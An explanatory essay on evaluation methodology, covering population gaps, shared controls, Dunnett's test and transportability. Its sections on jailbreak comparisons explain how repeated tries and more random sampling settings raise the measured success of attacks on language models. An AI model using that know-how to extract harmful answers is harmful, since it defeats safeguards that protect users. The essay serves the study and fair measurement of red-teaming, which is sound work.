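# When every arm beats the control because the reference population differs

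## Arms, controls and how a population gap lifts every arm

A controlled comparison estimates a treatment's effect by comparing the results of cases that received it with those of cases that did not. Medicine, schooling, road safety and AI testing all use such comparisons, and much of the vocabulary comes from clinical trials. An *arm* is one of the conditions being compared, such as a drug, a teaching method, a safety intervention on a language model, a new version of the model or a technique for attacking it. The *control* is the condition that the evaluator compares every arm with, often the older treatment or no treatment. Trials need a control because patients get better or worse for reasons unrelated to the drug. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Considerations for the Design and Conduct of Externally Controlled Trials* (2023) lists spontaneous change in the disease,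 the placebo effect and biased observation among the influences that a trial has to separate from the drug's effect.

Suppose a team tests three safety interventions on a chatbot. The control gives harmful answers to 26% of its test prompts, and the three arms give them to 9%, 12% and 15% of theirs. Every arm beats the control, which could mean that all three interventions work, some better than others. But if the control was tested on harder prompts, one intervention could be doing nothing and another could be making the chatbot worse. Readers can't tell which explanation is right from a table that lists only these four rates.

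The *reference population* is the set of prompts, people, attempts or cases that produced the control's result. The *target population* is the set of cases the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about, such as the requests that real users will send next month. The arms have their own population, which may match neither. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, use *estimand* for the exact quantity a study aims to estimate, including the population it applies to. In a study of smoking and gum disease, the average effect if every smoker quit is one estimand, and the effect among the smokers who did quit is another. *Unraveling Causality*, a review of epidemiological methods, states that nobody can define a measure of effect without first defining the target population.

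### Confounding, and what randomisation guarantees

Greenland and Robins (2009), in *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited*, use two groups to explain the basic problem. Group A receives the treatment, and the investigator wants to know how A would have fared without it. Nobody can observe that, so the investigator uses the average outcome of an untreated group B instead. If B's average differs from the one A would have had untreated, the comparison mixes that existing difference with the effect of the treatment. Greenland and Robins call this bias *confounding*. They call two groups *exchangeable* if both would have the same outcomes under the same treatment. To estimate the effect on A, it is enough that both groups would have the same outcomes without treatment.

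Collecting more data makes a confounded estimate more precise but does not remove the confounding. Bashir and colleagues illustrate this with an invented study in which, year after year, people in large, representative samples who own more bookshelves have healthier gums. Wealth and education explain both the bookshelves and the healthier gums.

Random allocation, such as by coin toss, cannot systematically follow age, income, the difficulty of a prompt or any other factor, even one that nobody thought to measure. It balances these factors only on average, so any one trial may still have more old people in one group. As Greenland and Robins point out, age will then confound that trial's comparison even though the allocation was random. Large imbalances become unlikely as the groups grow, and the confidence interval accounts for those that remain.

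Randomisation makes conditions comparable only if they were all included in it. Suppose a team randomises its prompts among three interventions but copies the control's figure from last year's report. The three arms are comparable with one another, but randomisation has done nothing to make them comparable with the control. Drug regulators call such a comparison group an external control. The FDA wants its members to be as similar as possible to the treated patients in every known factor that affects the outcome, because randomisation hasn't made the groups comparable.

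### The identity

Write Aₖ(P) for the average outcome of arm k on population P, and let k = 0 stand for the control. The evaluator ran the arms on P, but the control's figure comes from Q, the reference population. The comparison in the table is therefore Aₖ(P) − A₀(Q). Now subtract and add A₀(P), the result that the control would have had on the arms' own cases:

Aₖ(P) − A₀(Q) = [Aₖ(P) − A₀(P)] + [A₀(P) − A₀(Q)]

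The first bracket is the effect of arm k on population P. The second is the *population gap*, the difference in the control's result between the arms' population and the reference population. This split doesn't depend on a statistical model. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) derives the same split for a single treatment. The raw difference in means equals the effect on the treated plus the difference between the two groups' untreated means, and randomisation sets that second difference to zero.

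The second bracket contains no k, so the gap adds the same amount to every arm's row in the table. Agreement among the arms is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks. When ten arms beat a common control, all ten comparisons rest on one reference number, and a single mismatch in that number lifts them all.

Percentage reductions behave the same way, except that the terms multiply instead of adding. The ratio Aₖ(P)/A₀(Q) equals the arm's true ratio on P, Aₖ(P)/A₀(P), times A₀(P)/A₀(Q), which is again the same for every arm.

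### Easy and hard prompts

Without any intervention, the chatbot answers harmfully on 5% of easy prompts and 40% of hard ones. The control's test set had 60% hard prompts, so its score was 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 40% = 26%. The arms' test set had 20% hard prompts, so an arm with no effect would score 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%, less than half the control's score.

| What the arm does | Rate on easy prompts | Rate on hard prompts | Score on the arms' set | Difference from control, in points | Effect | Population gap |
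|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers both rates by a quarter | 3.75% | 30% | 9% | −17 | −3 | −14 |
| Nothing | 5% | 40% | 12% | −14 | 0 | −14 |
| Raises both rates by a quarter | 6.25% | 50% | 15% | −11 | +3 | −14 |

The intervention in the last row makes the chatbot worse on every kind of prompt, yet a press release could truthfully report 42% fewer harmful answers than the control. An arm would have to more than double both rates before it scored worse than the control. Larger test sets would not help, because they would narrow the error bars around 12% and 26% without closing the 14-point gap.

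*A First Course in Causal Inference* gives a real example, a 1986 comparison of two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of patients and a small puncture in 83%, yet surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). The surgeons had received the harder cases. About three quarters of the surgical patients had large stones, against under a quarter of the puncture patients. If stone size was the only difference that mattered, the puncture would have succeeded about 73% of the time on the surgical patients' mix of stones. With the puncture as the control, the identity then gives an effect of about +5 points for surgery and a population gap of about −9, which add up to the misleading raw difference of about −5 (the figures are rounded).

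### What survives the gap and what does not

Subtracting one row of the table from another cancels the control, so the difference between arm 1 and arm 2 is A₁(P) − A₂(P), which involves neither Q nor the gap. If the arms share P, the table therefore ranks them correctly for P, up to sampling error. In the chatbot table, the helpful intervention comes first and the harmful one last. But the evaluator loses the zero point that separates interventions that help from those that hurt.

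The gap can also make an effective arm look worse than the control. If we swap the two prompt sets, the control scores 12% on the easier one and the arms are tested on the harder one. An intervention that halves the harmful answers to every kind of prompt then scores 13%.

Image recognition offers a well-documented example. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original recipe as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across the models they tested, but the order of the models hardly changed. An evaluator might take the older network VGG-19 as the control, copy its 74.2% from the original test set, and run only newer networks on the new set. Every newer network would then score below the control, because the best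 score on the new set was 72.2%. Yet NASNet, one of the networks that reached 72.2%, beat VGG-19 by 8 points when both were tested on the original set and by 10 when both were tested on the new one. In the terms of the identity, the effect was +10.3 points and the population gap was −12.3, so NASNet would appear 2 points worse than the control.

Recht and colleagues tried hard to make the two sets equivalent, so anyone who has tried less hard should be worried. They attributed the drop to slightly harder images. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later found that much of it came from a statistical bias in the matching. The replication had controlled for a measure of image quality based on human judgements, but two populations can match on the recorded measure of difficulty and still differ in difficulty. After Engstrom and colleagues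 remeasured image quality and corrected for the bias, only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

The ImageNet results also show a limit of the identity, because the drop varied slightly between models. The best network on the original set lost 10.7 points, and AlexNet, a much older one, lost 12.5. The gap in the identity is still common to all arms, because the second bracket refers to the control alone. The raw difference can also be split into the effect on Q, Aₖ(Q) − A₀(Q), and a remainder, Aₖ(P) − Aₖ(Q), which does vary from arm to arm. Both splits are exact, but the first measures the effect on the arms' set, P, and the second measures it on the control's set, Q. The intervention that lowers both rates by a quarter prevents 3 harmful answers per hundred prompts on P and 6.5 on Q, and which figure matters depends on the target population.

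The order of the arms may also change on another population. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, ran 13 open language models through five sets of harmful prompts and scored every set with each of five methods. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks, but those in the middle were less stable, and one model adapted for finance moved across nine positions depending on the combination of prompts and scorer. An evaluator who finds arm 2 slightly ahead of arm 3 on P therefore learns little about their order on other populations.

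### Gaps that do not look like gaps

In the study by Khan and Hadfield-Menell, changing the prompt set while keeping the scorer fixed moved a model's rate of unsafe answers by a median standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so a 14-point gap like the one in the chatbot example is not unusual. Changing the scorer while keeping the prompts fixed moved the rate more, by about 16 points. On one set of prompts, the average unsafe rate was 97% under the set's own scorer and roughly 12% under the strictest of the others. If the control's figure comes from a different scorer, the second bracket includes the effects of both the scorer and any difference in prompts, and the evaluator sees only their sum.

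The number of attempts belongs there as well. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a published comparison of 17 jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Each jailbreak had about 50 tries at every harmful goal, while the control, the plain request with no technique applied, had one. For the model Llama 2 7B Chat, the control's published success rate was 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain request 50 tries, at a setting that makes the model's answers more random, it succeeded on 83% of the goals. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88%. The two judging systems were not identical, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but most of that jailbreak's apparent advantage over the control seems to come from the extra tries.

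A poor control condition is a separate fault with a different remedy. Mann and Djulbegovic (2012), in a commentary for the James Lind Library, describe eight company-sponsored trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with a fixed high dose of an older one, haloperidol. Patients on the newer drugs had fewer of the movement disorders that such medicines cause, which was predictable from the haloperidol dose. Perfectly matching the patients would have made the population gap zero and the first bracket a genuine effect, but the effect would still be measured against a comparison that no doctor should care about. Re-running a control on the arms' patients removes the false part of a win when there is a population gap, but in this case it would reproduce the same win.

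### From the two brackets to a procedure

To compare P and Q, the evaluator first writes down what each number in the table averages over. Chance can distort either bracket, and an ingredient shared by all the arms can give each of them a real effect in the first, so the evaluator checks both explanations before blaming a population mismatch. If the second bracket seems to be the cause, the evaluator looks at where the control's figure came from. Someone may have chosen its test cases because an earlier model failed on them, or taken the figure from an older run or from different people, as when Tesla compares its cars' crash figures with those of other drivers. The evaluator can also test directly whether the two sets of cases can be told apart before any intervention.

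Both bracketed terms require A₀(P), the control's result on the arms' own cases, which is missing. The evaluator can get it by running the control again on those cases. If that is impossible, the evaluator has to estimate it, for example by reweighting the control's old results to match the arms' share of hard prompts.

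## Writing down what each number is an average over

Before asking why every arm beat the control, the evaluator fills in the same six entries for the control and for each arm. The first two are where and when the cases came from and the rule for choosing them, such as "every request from the first week of March" or "requests on which an earlier model failed". The next three are how many attempts each case got, who or what scored the answers, and which cases or answers were excluded. The last is the model's settings: its version, any standing instructions from the developer, and the temperature, a number that controls how random its answers are.

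The record has to be this long because a model's measured harm rate can change even when the model doesn't. According to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, the rate also depends on how the testers try to elicit harm, how they score it, how they sample, and which attacks they have in mind.

The control's entries are usually the hardest to fill in, because someone else often produced its figure. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the model, benchmark and metric combinations, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported a result, the developers had filled in none of these fields and the outside groups about 17%. Only one party had reported results for 98% of the model and benchmark pairs, so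 there is rarely a second report to consult. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold about half the time. An evaluator who copies a control's figure from a report should therefore expect to write "to be checked" in some of the boxes rather than leave them blank, because a reader could take a blank to mean "none".

The table below fills in the record for a comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. In 2023, Huang, Gupta and colleagues reported that their new jailbreak succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for an established jailbreak, which is the control here.

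| Entry | Established jailbreak (control), 31% | New jailbreak (arm), 89% |
|---|---|---|
| Source and date of cases | One set of harmful requests, in a study from 2023 | The same |
| Selection rule | Requests that a model ought to refuse | The same |
| Attempts per request | 1 answer | 392 answers, of which a separate scoring model picked the most promising |
| Scorer | A classifier trained for the study | The same |
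| Exclusions | To be checked | Answers without any words, which the classifier had wrongly counted as successes |
| Model settings | One fixed configuration | 49 configurations, with 8 answers from each |

The cases and the scorer match, but the settings and the number of attempts don't. The difference in settings belongs in the comparison, because varying the settings is what the new jailbreak consists of. The difference in attempts doesn't, because real attackers can try 392 times with the established jailbreak too. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test. The established method had produced 500 successive versions of each attack and used only the last, so the study could have counted a success on any of 392 of those versions.

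NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, says that scoring should always be the same across the things an evaluator compares. It allows prompts and settings to differ if the aim is to find the most each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. The guide doesn't cover red-team testing, but the same distinction works for jailbreaks, provided the evaluator says which differences are part of the arm and which are incidental.

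### What an attack success rate estimates

An attack success rate, like any other result, needs an estimand. The tester uses the hundred prompts in a jailbreak test to learn about something wider than those prompts, and has to say what that is.

Chouldechova and colleagues do this with a *threat model* in three parts: a criterion for what counts as a harmful answer, a probability distribution over goals (the harmful things an attacker might ask for), and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information. Together with a rule for counting repeated attempts, these define the *attack success probability*, the chance that an attacker with a randomly drawn goal gets a harmful answer. In the actual test, a list of prompts stands in for the distribution of goals, and a *judge* (a person, a keyword rule or another model) stands in for the criterion.

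Two attack success rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. *Conceptual coherence* means that it makes sense to compare the two underlying probabilities. *Measurement validity* means that each rate accurately measures its own probability. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would be incoherent. In jailbreak research, comparing one attack's success rate over 392 attempts with another's over a single attempt is much the same mistake.

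### Counting attempts

Suppose a request has a probability p of getting a harmful answer on any single try. One try fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K

A request that works once in a hundred tries has a 1% chance of succeeding at least once with one attempt, 39% with 50 and 98% with 392. A request that works once in a thousand tries reaches 32% with 392. An arm with many attempts can therefore come close to 100% without making any single attempt more likely to succeed.

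The formula applies to one request at a time, so an evaluator can't correct a published average by substituting it for p. For example, two sets of 100 requests could both average a 20% success rate on a single try. If 20 requests in the first set always succeed and 80 never do, the rate is still 20% after 50 tries. If every request in the second set has a 20% chance of success on each try, practically all of them will have succeeded after 50 tries.

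Chouldechova and colleagues repeated Huang and colleagues' experiment on Llama 2 13B Chat with 100 requests, taking 49 answers to each request under every configuration. The single-try success rate stayed around 20% in nearly all configurations and changed only at the highest temperatures. However, the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the answers became more random. Randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on a given try, but it also raised many others from practically no chance to a small one, which is often enough with 49 tries. Huang and colleagues had concluded that some configurations made the model more vulnerable, but the extra vulnerability came mostly from combining random answers with repeated tries.

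In the 17-jailbreak study, the plain request's success rate rose from 31% with one try to 83% with 50. Most of the 17 jailbreaks had published rates below 60% on that model. Allowing for the different judges, the plain request would have beaten most of them if it had been given as many tries as they had. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who counts a success on any of K tries show that a new jailbreak beats K repetitions of the plain request.

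Researchers can also count successes differently even when the number of attempts is the same. If two prompt templates each work on a different half of the requests, the best single template succeeds on 50% of requests, while an attacker who may choose a template for each request succeeds on all of them. Papers have reported both kinds of figure as "Top-1". Researchers also differ in whether they tune an attack on the same requests they test it on. Few of these differences can be corrected for afterwards unless the researchers kept the result of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because the existing logs did not contain enough detail.

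### When the judge makes different mistakes on different arms

Matching every entry in the table still leaves a way for the comparison to go wrong. Let α be the true share of harmful answers. The judge flags a share t of the harmful answers, as it should, and a share f of the harmless ones, by mistake. On average, the measured rate is then

tα + f(1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both give harmful answers 50% of the time. The judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, but the measured rates are 46% for one system and 60% for the other, a difference of 14 points between two equally safe systems. Those figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, which gives 0.76 × 50% + 0.16 × 50% = 46%. For the second system, the shares are 90% and 30%, which gives 60%.

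If t and f are the same for all arms, the measured difference between two arms is t − f times the true difference, so an imperfect judge with t > f shrinks differences without reversing them. The population gap adds the same amount to every row of the results table, but if t and f vary between arms, each row gets its own error, and the arms can end up in the wrong order.

There is evidence that judges make more errors on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which two judges often misclassified one particular harmless behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful but seldom did so with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge put the success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT put it at 64% and 36%. The choice of judge therefore determined which model appeared safer. Error rates can also differ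 between jailbreaks. Some jailbreaks confuse a model into producing nonsense, and common judges tend to count certain kinds of nonsense as harmful.

An evaluator who knows t and f can solve the formula for the true rate:

α = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

For the two systems above, that gives (46 − 16)/60 and (60 − 30)/60, or 50% for both. The evaluator needs separate values of t and f for each arm, and can get them by having people label a random sample of each arm's answers. A single accuracy figure for all the answers would have hidden the problem. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format for language models that act as judges, calls for broken-down results where appropriate, along with any tests of the judge's validity. The correction also depends on the quality of the human labels. If nobody has defined a harmful answer, two careful people may label the same sample differently,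 and t and f will then depend on who labels it.

### Which population?

A list of prompts can misrepresent the goals as badly as a judge can misrepresent the criterion. Chu and colleagues, who ran the 17-jailbreak study, wrote ten requests for each of 16 kinds of forbidden use. They reported that jailbreaks on political topics succeeded more than 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political requests with the policy that was probably in force at the time. They found one request that the model clearly could not fulfill without breaking the policy, seven that were borderline, and two that were plainly allowed. Many only asked whether the model *could* do something. OpenAI has since rewritten the policy several times, which is one reason to keep the date in the record.

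Another of the 160 requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Across the whole set, the plain requests succeeded between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model. In adult content, one of the categories this request belongs to, the rates ran as high as 80% to 94%. The request is also an everyday question about dating, and hardly anyone would call an answer to such a question harmful. The estimated probability that a model will respond harmfully to it therefore depends on which of these groups we average over.

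Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Any single case belongs to many classes with different rates, and the case itself doesn't indicate which class to use. John Venn gave an example in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with consumption. A doctor deciding whether to send a consumptive Englishman there would reach opposite conclusions depending on which statistic he used.

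Hans Reichenbach, in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. In Venn's example that would be consumptive Englishmen, if there are reliable statistics on them. But each added detail leaves fewer people to count, and the narrowest class contains only the patient. Two classes may also be equally narrow and equally well studied, such as consumptive Englishmen over fifty and consumptive Englishmen who smoke. Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that rejecting the idea that probabilities are frequencies does not avoid the problem, because the other main accounts of probability face versions of it. He proposed treating conditional probabilities as the basic kind. On that view, a phrase like "the model's rate of harmful answers" is incomplete without an addition such as "to these requests".

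Unlike Venn's doctor, an evaluator seldom needs the probability for one particular request. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that the reference class problem is easier when making predictions about many cases at once, and that statistical tools can then reduce it efficiently, although they cannot solve it for an individual. A safety team that wants to know how many harmful answers to expect next month can work with an average, but it still has to decide what to average over.

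Even a single score on a single benchmark can be read as an average over two different populations of questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, separates *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, from *generalised accuracy*, its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. In NIST's analysis of 22 models, the two estimates look similar, but generalised accuracy has wider error bars because the benchmark's questions are only a sample from that universe. As a result, two models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider universe, and both conclusions can be correct because they concern different populations.

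### Starting from the decision

Researchers in causal inference start with the decision someone has to make, so they don't have to find the one correct class. In *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, Hernán and Robins (2016) recommend that anyone who has only existing records first describe the randomised trial that would have answered the question, which they call the *target trial*. Its protocol has seven components: eligibility criteria, treatments compared, assignment to treatment, length of follow-up, outcome, causal effect of interest, and analysis plan. The researchers then imitate each component as closely as their records allow.

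In their example, the question "Does hormone therapy cause breast cancer?" doesn't specify the population, the treatments being compared or the length of follow-up. The protocol specifies women within five years of menopause, between 2005 and 2010, with no history of cancer and no hormone therapy in the past two years. One group starts a combination of oestrogen and progestin and stays on it unless certain illnesses occur, while the other takes no hormone therapy. The outcome is a diagnosis of breast cancer within five years.

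Writing down what each number is an average over can show that a familiar comparison doesn't correspond to any trial. Earlier studies compared women already on hormones with women who had never taken them, but no trial could assign a woman to have already taken hormones for years without a heart attack. The therapy raised the risk of heart disease soon after women started it, so some of the most susceptible women may already have left the group of current users. Hernán and Robins think this may have helped to hide the early harm.

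In a target trial for the chatbot in the previous section, the company might take the requests that its users send in the month after release and randomly assign each one to the current model or to the model with the intervention, both with the settings that customers will get. Each request gets one answer. Reviewers who don't know which model wrote it decide whether it is harmful, and the company compares the two models' shares of harmful answers. The evaluator can then go through the six entries and list every departure from this trial. The list would include the control's 60% share of hard prompts, and also the arms' 20% share unless one in five user requests is hard.

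A security team that wants to know whether a determined attacker could get past the intervention needs a different trial, one that tests the requests such a person would make and allows hundreds of tries. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes red-teaming as adversarial rather than representative of a population. A red-team result therefore suits the security team but is a poor forecast of how often ordinary users will see a harmful answer, however carefully the testers worked. The right population depends on the decision, and an intervention could help with one population and do nothing for the other.

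Comparisons between kinds of harm need the same care. If a model fails on 40% of the adult-content prompts and 10% of the hate-speech prompts, the prompt writers may have set a harder test for adult content. Chouldechova and colleagues accept such a comparison when both sets of prompts are representative of the requests people actually send. The two rates then measure how often the model fails on each topic in use, but they don't show that it is inherently more vulnerable to one kind of request.

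The target trial also helps with exclusions. Hernán and Robins insist that eligibility depend only on what researchers could have known at the start, because selecting people by what happened afterwards can bias even a randomised trial. An evaluator who drops prompts after seeing the answers breaks that rule. For example, if one arm refuses the hardest prompts and the evaluator removes them from that arm as "no response", the arm and the control no longer cover the same population of prompts, even though they did when the test began.

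Studies that use patient records always differ from the target trial because ordinary clinical practice, rather than chance, decided who got which treatment, as *Prospective benchmarking of an observational analysis in the SWEDEHEART registry* explains. Researchers can adjust for confounding, but they can't be sure they have removed all of it. Hernán and Robins suggest checking for problems by also emulating the reverse trial, in which women already on hormones either stop or continue. If starting the therapy and stopping it both seem to lower the risk of cancer, at least one of the comparisons must have been unfair.

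Unlike doctors, AI evaluators can reuse the same request for the control and every arm. When they take the control in a results table from elsewhere, it's often to save time or money, and less often because the control no longer exists.

### Carrying a result over to other cases

Often the evaluator has results for one population and has to make a decision about another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, studied when it is legitimate to carry over a result in this way, and called the property *transportability*. In their first example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the researchers can take the result for each age group in Los Angeles and average the results using New York's ages:

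P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z), summed over the age groups z

Here do(x) means that the researchers give everyone treatment x, y is the outcome, and the asterisk marks New York. The same formula applies to the chatbot. The intervention that lowered both rates by a quarter prevented 1.25 harmful answers per hundred easy prompts and 10 per hundred hard ones. If only 5% of next month's requests are hard, it will prevent 0.95 × 1.25 + 0.05 × 10, or about 1.7 per hundred, compared with 3 per hundred on the arms' test set. The weighting methods for a control that nobody can re-run use the same idea.

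The formula is easy to misapply. In Pearl and Bareinboim's second example, nobody has recorded age, and z is language skill, which rises with age but doesn't affect the treatment or the outcome. New Yorkers score differently from people in Los Angeles. If that is because they are older, their response to the treatment may differ, and the researchers may need to adjust for it. If the ages are the same and New Yorkers learn the language earlier, the Los Angeles result holds in New York unchanged, and adjusting it would introduce an error. The recorded data can be identical in both cases, so the researchers need another source to tell them why the cities differ.

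Prompt length could play the same role as language skill. Suppose the requests in a new test set are longer than those in the old one. Users may have started asking for more complicated things, or for the same things with more pleasantries. Reading fifty of the requests might show which explanation is right, but a table of lengths and failure rates will not.

Pearl and Bareinboim draw their assumptions as a diagram of causes and effects, with an extra arrow pointing at each thing that might work differently in the two populations. Each missing arrow represents an assumption that the populations don't differ at that point, and applying a result from one to the other depends on these assumptions. For the chatbot, leaving out the arrow to "harmful answer" means assuming that a hard prompt is equally hard in both sets. If there is an arrow at every point, nothing learned in one population applies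 to the other. They remark that researchers like to declare threats publicly but keep their assumptions private, because listing threats looks prudent while stating an assumption attracts criticism. Many evaluation reports warn that the results "may not generalise". It would be more useful to write "we assume that hard prompts fail at the same rate in both sets", because somebody could check it.

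Even after naming the decision, the evaluator still faces the reference class problem when choosing z. Sorting prompts into easy and hard assumes that hard prompts are alike in whatever affects the intervention, and someone else could sort them by topic or language and get a different answer. Difficulty labels can also be unreliable. When NIST estimated how hard the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, were for 22 language models, the estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty that the question writers had assigned. An evaluator who balanced two test sets on the writers' labels could easily leave one of them harder for the models.

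The target population may also react to the intervention. If a company releases a model that blocks one kind of harmful request, some attackers will give up and others will switch to requests that still work, so the mix of requests depends on which arm the company releases. In Pearl and Bareinboim's third example, where the treatment changes z, the first formula gives the wrong answer, and the average has to use P\*(z | do(x)), the mix that would exist in the new population under that treatment. Nobody has seen that mix before release, but the evaluator can guess it or release the model to a small share of users and watch what they send.

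## Ruling out chance and a shared real effect

Once the evaluator knows what each number averages over, the next explanation to check is chance. Suppose eight interventions have no effect, and a team tests each one and the control on the same number of prompts of the same kind. Each arm is equally likely to beat or trail the control. If we treat the eight results as coin tosses, the probability that every arm beats the control is 1/2^8, or about 0.4%.

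If all eight arms are inert, the probability that every one beats the control is 11%. The nine conditions then differ only in their labels, so each is equally likely to finish last, and the control does so one time in nine (ignoring ties). In general, the probability that K inert arms all beat a control they are exchangeable with is 1/(K + 1), not 1/2^K.

The coin-toss calculation leaves out chance variation in the control. If the control happened to give unusually many harmful answers, every arm looks better by comparison. Each win is evidence that this happened, so it makes the next win more likely. If the first arm has won, the second wins two times in three, and if the first seven have won, the eighth wins eight times in nine.

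### The correlation between comparisons

Let each arm have n cases and the control n₀, and let σ² be the variance of a single result. An arm's average has variance σ²/n and the control's has σ²/n₀, so the difference between them has variance σ²/n + σ²/n₀. Two such differences have only the control's average in common, so their covariance is σ²/n₀. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives their correlation:

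(σ²/n₀) / (σ²/n + σ²/n₀) = n / (n + n₀)

The correlation is one half when the samples are equal in size. It approaches zero as the control's sample grows, and the coin-toss figure is right only in that limit. If the control's sample is tiny, the correlation is close to one, and eight inert arms would all beat the control almost half the time.

This derivation assumes that each condition has its own cases, but AI evaluators often run every condition on the same prompts. Ivanchenko and Yamnenko (2026), in *Dunnett's and Tukey's procedures under mixed model covariance structures*, show that the correlation is still one half when every subject goes through the control and each treatment once, provided the correlation between results is the same for every pair of conditions.

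### Dunnett's test and the size of the control

The statistician Charles Dunnett worked out in 1955 how to test several treatments against a shared control. For each arm, the test uses

t = (arm's average − control's average) / (s √(1/n + 1/n₀))

where s is the estimated standard deviation of a single result. For harm rates, where lower is better, the evaluator subtracts the other way round. With one arm and large samples, a one-sided test at the 5% level requires t to exceed 1.645. If a team used that threshold for eight inert arms, at least one would pass about 22% of the time. In Ivanchenko and Yamnenko's tables, Dunnett's threshold for eight arms is 2.381, which brings the chance of any false win back down to 5%. Simply dividing the 5% by eight would ignore the correlation and raise the threshold to 2.50, so the team would miss more real effects.

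If all eight arms pass even the lower threshold, luck is a poor explanation. Eight inert arms sharing a control the same size as each arm would all pass about once in 1,900 tests, which is rare enough for most purposes. Multiplying eight 5% chances together gives once in 26 billion, but that ignores the shared control.

Molloy, White and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group*, argue that trials of distinct treatments shouldn't need a stricter threshold just because the treatments share a control. That seems reasonable if someone will decide about each treatment separately, since nobody would adjust the threshold if each had its own trial. But a reader who is impressed that all eight arms won still has to allow for the shared control, because a control group that does badly by chance can make many arms falsely appear to win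 at once.

Since the control takes part in every comparison, it should get more cases than any one arm. *Imbalanced Randomization in Clinical Trials* (Chandereng, Wei and Chappell, 2018) shows that with K arms, the best split gives the control √K times as many cases as each arm. Suppose each arm has n cases and the control has n₀. Moving K cases from the control to the arms, one to each, lowers the variance of each comparison by about σ²/n² because the arm is larger, and raises it by about Kσ²/n₀² because the control is smaller. These changes balance when n₀ = √K × n.

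With 9,000 prompts and eight arms, the control should get about 2,350 prompts and each arm about 830. A team that gave all nine conditions the same number would need 23% more prompts for the same precision. The larger control also lowers the correlation between comparisons from 0.50 to 0.26. But in trials that drop unpromising arms partway through, the gain from an unequal split is usually fairly small, according to the review *Adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial*.

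None of this helps with a population gap, because averages from easy and hard prompts really differ. With 100 prompts in each condition, the 14-point gap in the chatbot example is 2.6 standard errors, which passes Dunnett's threshold for eight arms. With 10,000 prompts in each condition, it is 26 standard errors, so a larger sample strengthens the statistical evidence for the same wrong conclusion.

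### When the arms share an ingredient

All the arms may also beat the control because they really work. Each may work for its own reasons, or they may all share an ingredient that the control lacks. In the second case, the shared ingredient works, and each arm's distinctive features may add nothing.

*Megastudies* illustrate the difference well. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) defines them as very large field experiments that test many treatments at once on one sample, with the same objective outcome. An early example, *A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies* (Milkman, Gandhi and colleagues, 2022), randomly assigned Walmart pharmacy customers to receive one of 22 text reminders about flu shots or no message. The reminders raised vaccination by 2.0 percentage points on average, and all 22 did significantly better than no message.

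The same group's next pharmacy study shows more clearly what the arms had in common. In *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*, Milkman, Ellis and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 3.66 million customers of the US pharmacy chain CVS to one of eight sets of texts about COVID-19 boosters or to no message. One set suggested a time and place for an appointment, another reported local infection rates, and another offered a free round trip with Lyft. Among customers who received no message, 5.09% got a booster at CVS within 30 days. Each set of texts raised that figure by 0.95 to 1.20 percentage points.

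The best and worst sets differed by only about a quarter of a point, although the average gain over the control was 1.05 points. All eight sets reminded people twice, a week apart, that a booster was recommended and waiting for them. One set contained little else, and it raised vaccination by 1.01 points. The other seven seem to get most of their benefit from the same reminder.

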